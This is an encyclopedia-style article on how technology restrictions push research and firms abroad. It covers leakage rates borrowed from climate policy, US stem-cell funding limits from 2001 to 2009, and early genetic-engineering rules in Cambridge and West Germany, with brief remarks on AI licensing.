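# Relocation of research and firms abroad in response to domestic technology restrictions

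## How relocation weakens a national restriction

When a country restricts a technology, some of the restricted work may continue in another country that allows it. Relocation is the movement of that work, or of the people, machines or company that do it, to another jurisdiction because of the restriction. Over the past half-century, governments have restricted technologies including genetic engineering, encryption software, human stem-cell research and bitcoin mining, and lawmakers now debate limits on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm such work might do often crosses borders more easily than the law does. For example, a pathogen that escapes from a foreign laboratory can still reach the country that banned the experiment. How much of a restriction's benefit is left when some of the risky work moves abroad?

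One proposal for regulating AI is a licensing regime, which would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model above a set threshold. This would mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They depend on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power that run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that only a few countries have the compute, energy and skilled people for frontier development, so a developer that wanted to leave would have few countries to choose from.

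### Ways to respond to a restriction

Suppose a government restricts experiments on a certain virus. A laboratory that has been doing them can comply by getting the permit and installing the safety equipment, or it can stop. It can switch to a harmless relative of the virus that the law doesn't cover, or look for another way to continue at home, such as private funding if the rule covers only public grants. It can keep its staff at home and have foreign partners run the restricted experiments and send back the data. Or it can move abroad, wholly or partly. A company might move its scientists, its machines, or only its legal seat, which is where it is incorporated or headquartered.

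*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Such an organisation may build the system elsewhere or never build it. Discussions of regulatory flight tend not to distinguish these outcomes, though they are nearly opposite for the regulator.

A national restriction reduces risky activity when researchers and firms stop the work or switch to a safer substitute. If they comply and continue, they may run as many experiments as before but make each one less dangerous, a gain that a simple count of experiments would not show. They can also defeat the restriction without moving abroad, by finding another way to do the restricted work at home.

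Activity abroad can also grow without anyone moving. Foreign laboratories that already work on the virus may pick up the contracts and funding that the domestic one has lost. In climate policy, this expansion by foreign rivals may be the larger effect. Sato and Burke, writing for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, call it simplistic to picture companies packing up and moving production abroad because of climate rules. They consider the fear of being undercut far more important. Foreign competitors push down prices at home and erode profits, until other countries look like a safer place for the industry's next investment. Counting only the companies that leave would miss most of this.

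### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rise in an activity abroad that a restriction causes, divided by the fall it causes at home. It combines the effects of relocation, work through foreign partners and expansion by foreign rivals. If a restriction cuts activity by 100 units at home and raises it by 30 abroad, the leakage rate is 30%, and the restriction reduces worldwide activity by 70 units.

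The concept comes from climate policy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. At 100%, the policy leaves global emissions unchanged. Above 100%, it raises them, though the panel considered this unlikely in practice. The rate can also be negative, for example when a carbon price at home leads to cleaner technology that foreign producers then adopt.

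A restriction with moderate leakage is still worth having, at least judged by its net effect. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), considers a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes. If emissions elsewhere rise by 95 tonnes, hardly any policymaker will want the policy, even though global emissions fall slightly. If they rise by 20 or 30 tonnes, the environmental benefit remains significant, but a debate focused on the leaked tonnes can still defeat the policy.

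The leakage rate counts only changes that the restriction caused, both at home and abroad. If activity abroad rises by 50 units but 20 of those would have come anyway, only 30 count. The rate also gives every unit equal weight, although units often differ in how much harm they do. RFF points out that moving steel production abroad leaks little carbon if the foreign mill is clean. An unsupervised foreign laboratory, by contrast, could pose more risk than a domestic one. The share of risk reduction that an AI licence would lose is therefore the leakage rate multiplied by the relative risk abroad (the risk from one unit of the activity done abroad, divided by the risk from one unit done at home without the restriction).

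### Estimates from climate policy

Economists' estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled research on schemes in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits. In 25 studies that simulated a policy's effects in advance, leakage ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, reviewed both models and after-the-fact studies and found average leakage of 10–30% for whole economies, but warned that it may be much higher in particular sectors.

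Estimates based on observed trade are near the bottom of that range or below it. Using plant-level data from 140 countries, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* that leakage offsets 13% of domestic emissions reductions in cement and steel. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. It finds a median leakage rate of about 3% but an average of 14%, because rates are much higher in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. Typical estimates of carbon leakage therefore range from 3% to 30%, though some are much higher.

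Chen and colleagues pooled the after-the-fact studies and found no statistically significant effect in three studies of international trade in goods, or in four studies of whether companies shift emissions to their own plants outside the scheme. They did find a significant effect in four studies of investment. Companies under the European and Chinese schemes tended to put new capital, or new subsidiaries, in places without such a scheme. The studies are few and their pooled figures are not leakage rates, but they fit Sato and Burke's account, in which companies keep existing plants open and build new ones elsewhere. For a technology restriction, this is a reason to watch where new laboratories and data centres are built, as well as whether existing ones close.

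Models tend to predict more carbon leakage than studies of actual policies later find, partly because governments shielded the industries most likely to leave. The EU, for example, gave free permits to exposed sectors. Carbon prices were also low, averaging $1.40 per tonne in January 2015 and only $10.90 at the end of 2021 across the cement and steel plants that Teusch and colleagues tracked. Many after-the-fact studies therefore measure the effects of mild policies that protected exposed industries, whereas modellers can simulate harsh ones.

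Differences in method explain some of the rest. Researchers using observed data see only particular companies or sectors, so they cannot add up leakage across the whole economy, and they struggle to separate the effect of the carbon price from that of a recession or a jump in energy costs. Modellers can isolate the policy's effect but have to rely on strong assumptions. One common assumption is that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out investment leakage, so the models probably predict too little of it. Low prices can't fully explain the rest either. Chen and colleagues point out that China's pilot schemes leaked investment at an average price of about $5 per tonne, though some of it went to other Chinese regions.

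Applying any of these percentages to stem cells or AI would be a mistake. A carbon price makes cement somewhat more expensive, while a ban ends the work altogether and gives the people doing it a stronger reason to leave. Cement works are also hard to move. According to the German environment agency's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026), companies cannot easily relocate physical production sites. A programmer with a laptop does not have this difficulty. These differences suggest higher leakage for some technologies, but scarce skills and equipment suggest lower leakage for others.

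The effect of other countries' rules probably does carry over to technology restrictions. In one modelling study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% when China joins the EU's effort, because production then has far fewer places to go.

### Place-based and sale-based rules

Whether moving helps depends on how the law is written. A place-based rule applies to work done inside a territory, so a scientist can escape a ban on an experiment by doing it in another country. A company that moves its laboratory abroad but keeps the same customers is still bound by a sale-based rule, which applies to anyone who sells into the territory, wherever the work was done.

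Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU standards through markets. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she argues that a large jurisdiction can set rules for the world when it regulates consumer markets, which stay where they are, but has much less power over capital, which can leave. The effect also depends on companies finding it impractical to make a separate version for the strict market. Where they can do so easily, a rule on what may be sold in a territory protects buyers there but changes little elsewhere.

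Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country. A developer that moved from Berlin to Dubai would still be subject to the Act if it kept selling in Germany.

Governments can also supplement a rule based on where goods are made with one based on where they are sold. EU emissions trading covers plants in Europe, and since January 2026 the EU has also imposed carbon tariffs on imports of carbon-intensive goods, according to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*. Exporters can respond by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and selling the dirtier ones elsewhere, which Resources for the Future (RFF) calls "reshuffling", with little change in total emissions.

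A company can escape a sale-based rule by leaving the market, but the larger the market, the more revenue it gives up. *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, from the think tank Centre for European Reform, argues that digital firms lose more by withdrawing than exporters of goods do. A manufacturer can sell its goods to other buyers instead, but an online service can already reach users nearly everywhere, so it cannot replace the revenue it gives up in Europe. Smaller countries have less leverage, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, raises the concern that the UK's limited market leaves it open to regulatory flight.

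A more serious gap arises when the research itself is dangerous, because work can go on for a long time before anyone sells anything. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A rule that starts at the point of sale comes too late to prevent an accident or theft at that stage in another country.

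### Evidence that a restriction caused a move

People and companies move abroad for many reasons, so a departure after a new restriction does not show that the restriction caused it. The standard way to estimate the effect is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted group. Suppose that 2% of the scientists in a field emigrated each year before a restriction and 7% did afterwards, while emigration in a neighbouring unrestricted field rose from 2% to 4% over the same years. The rate rose by five percentage points in the restricted field and two in the other, so the estimated effect is three percentage points. This estimate depends on the assumption that emigration would have changed equally in both fields without the restriction.

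The comparison group in a study of a restriction has to be one that the restricted work did not move into. This assumption is especially likely to fail in studies of leakage. Teusch and colleagues report that emissions from cement and steel plants under carbon pricing stayed flat between 2015 and 2022, while emissions from plants without it rose. If some production had shifted from the first group to the second, the gap between them would count the same tonnes twice, once as a fall and once as a rise, and would overstate the emissions avoided. Teusch and colleagues estimated leakage separately, from trade data.

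The best evidence of relocation is observed moves compared with a sound comparison group. A count of moves alone is the next best, since it at least records what people did. Press anecdotes are much weaker, because the press covers companies that leave but seldom those that stay, and a company's own explanation may leave out lower taxes or a better offer. Survey intentions are weaker still, because a researcher can tick "would consider leaving" without giving anything up or having to find a job or a visa.

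Threats to leave deserve the least weight, because the people who make them usually want the rule dropped. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group with its own stake in the dispute, accuses companies of exaggerating the risk of carbon leakage, in which emissions move abroad with production, to win exemptions and compensation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same argument in AI, where OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. That forecast may prove correct, but it comes from a company that the rules would bind.

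Sincere claims about relocation can also mislead. In November 2021, a House of Commons committee heard both that there was no real evidence of carbon leakage and that, according to the chemical industry, it was already happening. Sato and Burke attribute the conflict to two meanings of "carbon leakage". One side meant only production that climate policy had driven abroad, while the other could point to any offshoring, including the long shift of manufacturing to China.

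Few firms may leave under a restriction because the government has exempted or compensated the industries most likely to go. Bradford wrote in 2014 that feared relocations to countries with lax pollution rules had "not materialized in large numbers", but governments have often made such concessions, so this is weak evidence of how many firms would leave under a strict rule.

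## Stem-cell scientists under the US funding limits of 2001–2009

From 2001 to 2009, the US government limited which research on human embryonic stem cells it would fund, and many people expected scientists in the field to leave the country. The cells come from early embryos and can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Biologists wanted them for studying how the body forms, and hoped eventually to use them to replace diseased tissue. But obtaining the cells normally destroys the embryo, which opponents regarded as taking a human life. Scientists list their institutions when they publish, so there are unusually good records of who did this research and where.

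### What the policy restricted

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Cells from a single embryo can go on dividing in the laboratory as a "line", which scientists can share and experiment on for years. Creating a new line, known as derivation, destroys an embryo. Thomson used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred the federal health department from funding research that destroys embryos.

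That law left open whether the government could fund later work on the cells. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of US biomedical research, said the government could (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Scientists could apply for federal grants to study any cell line that someone else had derived with private money, including lines not yet created. The NIH planned to review the first applications in April 2001 but cancelled the meeting days beforehand, while the new George W. Bush administration reconsidered the rules.

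Bush's policy, announced on 9 August 2001, allowed federal funding for research on stem-cell lines that already existed by that date, but not on any newer line, even one derived privately. The limit stayed in force until 9 March 2009. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for deriving and studying new lines wherever state law allowed it. A laboratory that took federal money as well as private money for unapproved lines had to keep the two operations physically separate.

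The approved lines were a poor substitute for new ones. Bush said that more than 60 would qualify, but Levine counted only 21 five years later. All of them had grown on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. A study of nine of them also found serious abnormalities as the lines aged.

The NIH had made no grants under the 2000 rules for human embryonic stem-cell research, so Bush's policy brought the field its first federal funding, though it allowed less than scientists had been led to expect. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern 2012) reports that the government was spending about $24 million a year on this research by 2005. Any estimate of the research lost to the policy therefore has to use the 2000 rules as its baseline, even though no grants were ever made under them.

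Unlike a place-based rule, Bush's policy applied only to federal money, so a scientist could escape it by changing funders and staying put.

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

In the best-known departure, the stem-cell biologist Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for the University of Cambridge in 2001. Before he left, the trade publication Infection Control Today reported that he found the American political environment too unstable for research that takes years. Harry Griffin of the Roslin Institute in Scotland, which had cloned Dolly the sheep, said in The Scientist's *Scientists seek passports to freer environments* that he was sure there would be a "reverse brain drain" to Europe.

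Pedersen's move became a symbol of what Bush's policy would do, but the funding limit can't have caused his decision to leave. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported his plans on 17 July, more than three weeks before the speech in which Bush announced the policy. Pedersen attributed his move to political uncertainty, and there was real uncertainty after the NIH cancelled its April meeting. If that was his motive, a government can lose a scientist while it is still deciding on a restriction, and a study that counts only departures after the restriction takes effect will miss him.

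### How much research the United States lost

Furman and colleagues started from 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells listed in a June 2001 NIH report. They counted the papers that cited these each year to 2007 and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States or abroad. For comparison, they did the same with about 50 core papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, and laboratories could not easily switch between them. The difference-in-differences estimate measures how much the gap between US and foreign research grew in stem cells beyond any growth in RNA interference.

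US stem-cell research output was an estimated 35–40% below the expected level. Relative to that level, it was lowest in 2003, at 40%, then recovered to 67% in 2004 and 79% in 2007, by which time the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

Output at the 25 leading US universities fell by about 33% on average, but returned almost to the expected level after 2003. At other US institutions it fell by 46% and had not fully recovered by 2007. Furman and colleagues attribute the difference to private money, which leading universities could raise more easily. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several Harvard professors kept separate laboratories for work that the government would not fund.

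The policy probably does not explain all of the early decline. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 would have begun before Bush took office or soon after. Yet the estimated shortfall for 2001 is already 51%. Their estimate for 1999, two years before Bush's policy, is also more than a third below the expected level, though it is only marginally significant. The figures for single years are rough because they are based on just 16 core papers.

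Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010 and recorded the countries where their authors worked. The US share was 34%, compared with 34% in RNA interference and 29% in other stem-cell research over the same years. They conclude that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of this research in the country.

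Most of the disagreement comes from the different periods the studies cover. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total, so even a deep US slump in those years could hardly change a share calculated over the whole decade. They too describe an early lag followed by a recovery.

The studies also measure different things. Furman and colleagues counted everything that cited the core papers. That came to far more articles than Vakili and colleagues found on the subject worldwide, so many of the citing papers must have been about something else. Vakili and colleagues compared the US share with its share in other fields, and had too few early papers to measure how it changed. If the United States would otherwise have kept an unusually large lead in a field it had pioneered, an ordinary share of 34% could still be a loss.

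The way papers were assigned to countries explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country with an author on it, which favours Americans who worked with foreign partners. But when Furman and colleagues counted any paper with a US address as American, their estimates barely changed.

The choice of comparison group matters more. When Furman and colleagues replaced RNA interference with research on adult and animal stem cells, they still found a US shortfall of 36% in 2002–2003, but none in 2004–2007. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds, but switching would have increased US work on other stem cells and made the shortfall look larger. The smaller gap with this comparison therefore implies that the United States was losing ground in stem-cell research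 generally. RNA interference is the better comparison if the policy also held back related work in the same laboratories, but using it overstates the policy's effect if other countries were catching up for their own reasons.

There is good evidence of a temporary slump, because the slump appears with every comparison group, but weak evidence of a lasting loss.

### Scientists who moved abroad

US stem-cell output can fall because scientists emigrate or because they change subject. MEDLINE, the US government's index of biomedical papers, offers more direct evidence of emigration. It lists authors' institutions, so a scientist whose address changes from San Francisco to Cambridge, England, has probably moved.

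From 1998 to 2002, among US researchers who moved to another city, those working on human embryonic stem cells were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists. The share of these stem-cell researchers going abroad jumped in 2003, soon fell, and after 2005 was lower than the share among other life scientists. The 2003 difference between the two groups is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

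Other stem-cell researchers are a closer match, since they have similar training and compete for similar jobs. The 2003 spike still appears when they are the only comparison group, which makes it less likely that stem-cell scientists as a whole had become more mobile. The evidence is still weak, because only one year out of eleven stands out and the group studied is small, with few members moving in any year. Identifying the group by publications about the cells may also exaggerate emigration, because it leaves out newcomers who stayed in America and gave up before publishing.

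In 2005 Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed US stem-cell scientists and received 365 usable replies, a response rate of 35%. In January 2006 he put similar questions to biomedical scientists in less contentious fields and received 1,029 replies. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others, though such a move could be within the United States. Among junior scientists, 21% of those in stem-cell research named another country as their preferred destination if they moved, compared with 7% in the other fields. Levine thought this difference probably reflected the larger number of foreigners in stem-cell research.

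He also asked about job offers, and published the results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). According to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*, stem-cell researchers were 1.6 times as likely as other medical researchers to have received an offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. An offer is firmer evidence than an intention, because an employer has to make it. But employers compete for researchers in any promising new field, and without a survey from before 2001, no one can tell how much of the difference the policy caused.

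The offers do not seem to have led many scientists to leave. Soon after Levine's respondents reported them, embryonic stem-cell scientists who moved were going abroad less often than other life scientists. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) did find that permissive rules predicted which countries stem-cell scientists preferred. Singapore appealed particularly to them. China appealed to US scientists in many biomedical fields, but mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora, so even a permissive country with money to spend was not a realistic destination for many scientists.

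### Moving to California instead

Scientists could also find more supportive governments in some US states. In November 2004, Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. That was about $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. New Jersey had committed public money a few months before California, and Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland soon followed, but all four states committed much less than California.

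Among embryonic stem-cell scientists from outside California who moved to another city, the proportion choosing California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to the 7% typical of life scientists. Those already in California became less likely to leave. The rise is statistically significant, including in a comparison with other stem-cell researchers, so the evidence for moves to California is better than that for moves abroad. However, the rise was brief and began from an unusually low point, and its peak was five percentage points above the normal 7%.

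Among scientists who moved, the share going abroad fell at about the time that the share going to California rose, as one would expect if they were choosing California instead of another country. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when a larger share goes to California, a smaller share must go everywhere else. The fall in departures from California is more persuasive evidence, because it suggests that the promise of money kept scientists there who might otherwise have left.

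California also has a mild climate and a large biotechnology industry, which attract scientists of every kind. Levine's surveys help separate these attractions from the policy. Human embryonic stem-cell scientists were 42 percentage points more likely than other biomedical researchers to place California among their three preferred states. But when Levine asked heads of stem-cell laboratories for the most important influence on a move, 37% chose the strength of the collaborator network and only 15% chose state funding.

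Much of California's attraction must at first have been the promise of money, because lawsuits prevented the state from selling the bonds. It made its first grants, worth $12.1 million, in April 2006. Furman and colleagues point out that little state money of any kind had arrived when US research began to recover in 2004. Private donors are a better explanation for the start of the recovery.

State money probably helped to sustain US research on human embryonic stem cells. Vakili and colleagues compared states that began funding the research in 2005–2006 with states that never did. Publications followed similar trends in both groups until about 2007, then rose sharply in the states with early funding and fell in the others. California eventually produced 30% of US papers in the field and Massachusetts 12%. Both were already centres of biomedical research, so their growth was not all due to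 state grants, but the two groups diverged soon after the funding began, which is consistent with the grants having had an effect.

For opponents of embryonic stem-cell research, a laboratory's move to California was no better than a move to Cambridge, England, because neither reduced the amount of research in the world. A count of emigrants would leave out the move to California.

### Foreign partners and rivals

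American scientists could also stay in the United States and work with colleagues in countries with fewer restrictions. Furman and colleagues found that the number of papers written only by Americans fell the most. The number with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001, but the policy had no detectable effect on it afterwards. A foreign partner could do the experiments that federal money would not cover while the American laboratory did the rest.

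Vakili and colleagues see the same response in the choice of partners, but American embryonic stem-cell scientists chose partners in countries with flexible policies no more often than the supply of partners would predict. From 2002 to 2010, these scientists worked with co-authors in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with co-authors in constraining countries. For Americans in other stem-cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was 1.5. Flexible countries produced 54% of embryonic stem-cell papers and constraining countries 11%, a ratio of almost 5, compared with about 1.5 in the other fields. The resilience of joint papers that Furman and colleagues found is better evidence for this kind of leakage.

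Foreign scientists could expand their work without any American help. Vakili and colleagues cite Dominique McMahon's interviews in China, India and Brazil, in which several people said that American reluctance made the field a good one to enter. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support in the same period. This would be expansion by foreign rivals, though some of these countries were investing more in science generally and might have entered the field anyway.

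The clearest shift was in derivation, the step that destroys embryos. Moon and Cho (2014), whose results Vakili and colleagues summarise, found that the US contribution to derivation research was 6.12% lower than its performance in embryonic stem-cell research overall. Countries with flexible policies did relatively more derivation, especially between 2002 and 2005. Congress had denied federal money for derivation before Bush acted, but under the rules of 2000 an American who derived a line privately could have supplied it to colleagues with federal grants. After August 2001, those colleagues could no longer use their grants to study new lines, which removed much of the reason to create them. Derivation accounted for less than 10% of papers in the field, so even a real shift barely affects the total.

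This evidence does not yield a leakage rate, which would require an estimate of how much foreign research rose because of the US policy. The gap between American and foreign output cannot provide that estimate, because it widens whether Americans do less research or foreigners do more. Apart from the US shortfall, Furman and colleagues estimate that stem-cell research grew about 8% more than RNA interference research after 2001, but the true figure could be anything from a fall of more than 40% to a doubling. Given that range, foreign laboratories may have replaced all of the lost American work or none of it.

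### Company research

Bush's policy limited the work that universities could fund but not what companies could do with their own money. Even so, Huang and Jong (2014) found in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialisation* that after the funding limit, US companies started fewer cell-therapy projects relative to companies elsewhere, and the projects they did start failed more often. Their data covered 633 cell-therapy projects that companies around the world began between 1989 and 2013, and 868 deals between universities and companies.

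Huang and Jong's explanation is that companies depend on publicly funded science. Universities supply ideas for new treatments, help solve problems in development, and train the people companies hire. Much of this knowledge passes through personal contact, so when university research in a field weakens, nearby companies suffer most. Restricting academic research can therefore reduce commercial research that remains legal, even if no company moves abroad.

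The damage extended beyond embryonic stem cells to kinds of cell therapy that the federal government still supported. Huang and Jong interpret this as a spillover from the policy, but anything else that made the United States a worse place to develop cell therapies after 2001 could have produced the same pattern. Their comparison with foreign companies rules out worldwide changes in the industry, but not changes specific to the United States.

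### A funding limit compared with a legal constraint

Scientists in some other countries faced legal constraints on the research itself. Vakili and colleagues classified ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, as constraining and 34 as flexible. They also reported each group's share of the world's papers.

| Country or group | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
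|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constraining countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| France | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The constraining countries had less than half the share in embryonic stem-cell research that they had in the comparison fields, while the United States had at least as large a share as in either. Germany is the most instructive case because its rules, like Bush's, treated existing lines differently from new ones. Scientists in Germany could work on existing lines but could not derive new ones, even with private money, whereas American scientists could look for a private donor to fund the derivation.

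The table oversimplifies the comparison. Vakili and colleagues gave each country one label for the whole period, although some relaxed their rules. They counted countries as constraining if they had explicit prohibitions or if cultural norms discouraged the work, and public hostility could have kept scientists away even without a law. They also classed Japan as constraining, while Furman and colleagues list it among the countries with more permissive policies. Leaving Japan out does not change the result, because the remaining constraining countries have 7% of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 19% and 15% in the comparison fields.

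A few American states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, restricted embryo research by law, which allows a second test. Levine found that heads of stem-cell laboratories in restrictive states rated their chance of leaving their institution 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after controlling for age, tenure and the general appeal of the state, though these ratings reflected only intentions. The MEDLINE records show that embryonic stem-cell scientists were concentrated in supportive states, but those who moved were not significantly more likely than other life scientists to choose such a state. Many embryonic stem-cell scientists had probably settled in supportive states already.

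A legal constraint therefore seems to reduce research at home far more than a funding limit does when other funders are available. It also removes the option of using other funding, which kept many American scientists from leaving, so it could cause more relocation. The shares in the table don't show whether it does, because Germany's share would fall whether a German scientist moved to Britain or switched to adult stem cells.

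## Genetic engineering laboratories and companies under local, German and EU rules

Companies have more ways to respond to a restriction than university stem-cell scientists had under Bush's funding limit. A company can shelve plans for a factory in one country while keeping its researchers there, or move a project to a laboratory it already owns abroad. Cambridge, Massachusetts, West Germany and the EU all restricted genetic engineering, and companies responded differently in each place.

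### The Cambridge ordinance

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this "recombinant DNA" could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in 1976. According to *One city's concern* (The Press, 1977), these covered the NIH's own scientists and federally funded universities, but not industry.

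Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, but Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, opposed it. The city council held two hearings in June and July 1976, which drew overflow audiences according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council then asked for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the higher levels of containment, while lower-risk work could continue. It later extended the moratorium.

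Meanwhile, a board of local citizens heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council passed almost all of the board's recommendations into law, and even Vellucci voted for them.

The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months, hardly long enough to build and staff a laboratory elsewhere, and the ordinance then allowed the research. The case is therefore not evidence of what scientists would do under a lasting ban. It does suggest that regulation need not drive companies away, because one of the world's largest groups of biotechnology companies later grew up there.

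### Why biotechnology companies chose Cambridge

Lipson and Chalfen, who had both worked for Cambridge's health department, report in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (2000) that by 2000 more than 40 companies were working with recombinant DNA in the city of about 100,000 people. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the 1976 hearings for this. That is plausible, because a company starting elsewhere in 1980 could not know whether the neighbours would object once it had paid for a building, while Cambridge had already debated the issue and written down its conditions.

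Biogen, the usual example, began in Geneva in 1978 and opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982. Vellucci came to the opening and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes". Vijee Journalist's *From Controversy to Cure* attributes the laboratory's opening there to the city's clear rules.

The order of events weakens this account. Biogen announced in the autumn of 1980 that it would build in East Cambridge, where it planned to do research and make products in limited quantities. The city had rules for research but none designed for manufacturing. McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture*, reported that the council recalled its citizen board two weeks after the announcement to consider calls for stiff new rules. The following April, the council voted eight to one to extend the ordinance and made companies share the cost of enforcing it, according to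 The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen therefore chose Cambridge before it knew what rules would apply to its manufacturing, and it stayed while the council rewrote the rules.

Biogen also had a simpler reason to be in Cambridge: its founders included Phillip Sharp of MIT and Walter Gilbert of Harvard, and a young company that relies mainly on its scientists' knowledge benefits from being near their laboratories. Biotechnology companies gathered near universities in California too. Genentech, one of the earliest, started near San Francisco in 1976, without an ordinance like Cambridge's. Berkeley and San Diego also sought to regulate university research, according to the library record for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, so local controversy was common in places with strong biology departments. Universities could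 therefore lead to both a DNA ordinance and a biotechnology industry in the same city.

Property also mattered. David Clem, a city councillor at the time of the hearings, later converted old industrial buildings for biotechnology companies. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes him as the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi, and argues that historians have paid too little attention to what keeps science in particular cities.

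The best evidence for the clear-rules account is that the industry itself later asked for such rules, since companies rarely request regulation that doesn't benefit them. Other towns in the area copied the Cambridge ordinance. The historian Robin Scheffler found that left-wing activists and populist mayors requested these rules at first, and that property developers and the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, did so later (MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*). But once neighbouring towns had similar rules, the ordinance no longer gave companies much reason to choose Cambridge over them.

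The industry probably grew in the Boston area because of Harvard and MIT, though the ordinance may have removed one obstacle and influenced which town a company chose. The ordinance was also mild enough that a company could comply with it and do nearly everything it wanted, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of stricter rules.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

The lack of a law setting out the conditions for a genetic engineering plant was a problem for West German companies for most of the 1980s. Hoechst, a chemical and pharmaceutical company in Frankfurt, planned a $40 million project to make human insulin with modified bacteria. It had three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting a precursor called proinsulin from them, and converting that into insulin. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reports that the state authorities approved the second stage, then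 reversed the decision after environmental groups objected. Hoechst's chairman called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

The officials responsible had little expertise in the subject. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, they consulted a central commission on biological safety on every question about the risks, although no law defined the commission's role in licensing. The paper's leading example is Hoechst's insulin. Williams reports in *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning* that companies also had to consider that the law might become much stricter, since a parliamentary commission had recommended a total ban on releasing genetically modified microorganisms into the environment.

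In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*, the court reasoned that nobody could build or operate such a plant until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology.

Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in June 1990. It required companies and laboratories to notify the authorities of work with modified organisms or obtain their consent, and to take safety measures that depended on the risk. Researchers and companies complained about the paperwork, and in 1993 parliament amended the Act to shorten deadlines and simplify procedures for lower-risk work. Hoechst got its approval in June 1994, for a plant that now cost $66.8 million. The amendment may have helped, but The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reports that the application had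 been pending for more than two years. The company began production only in the late 1990s.

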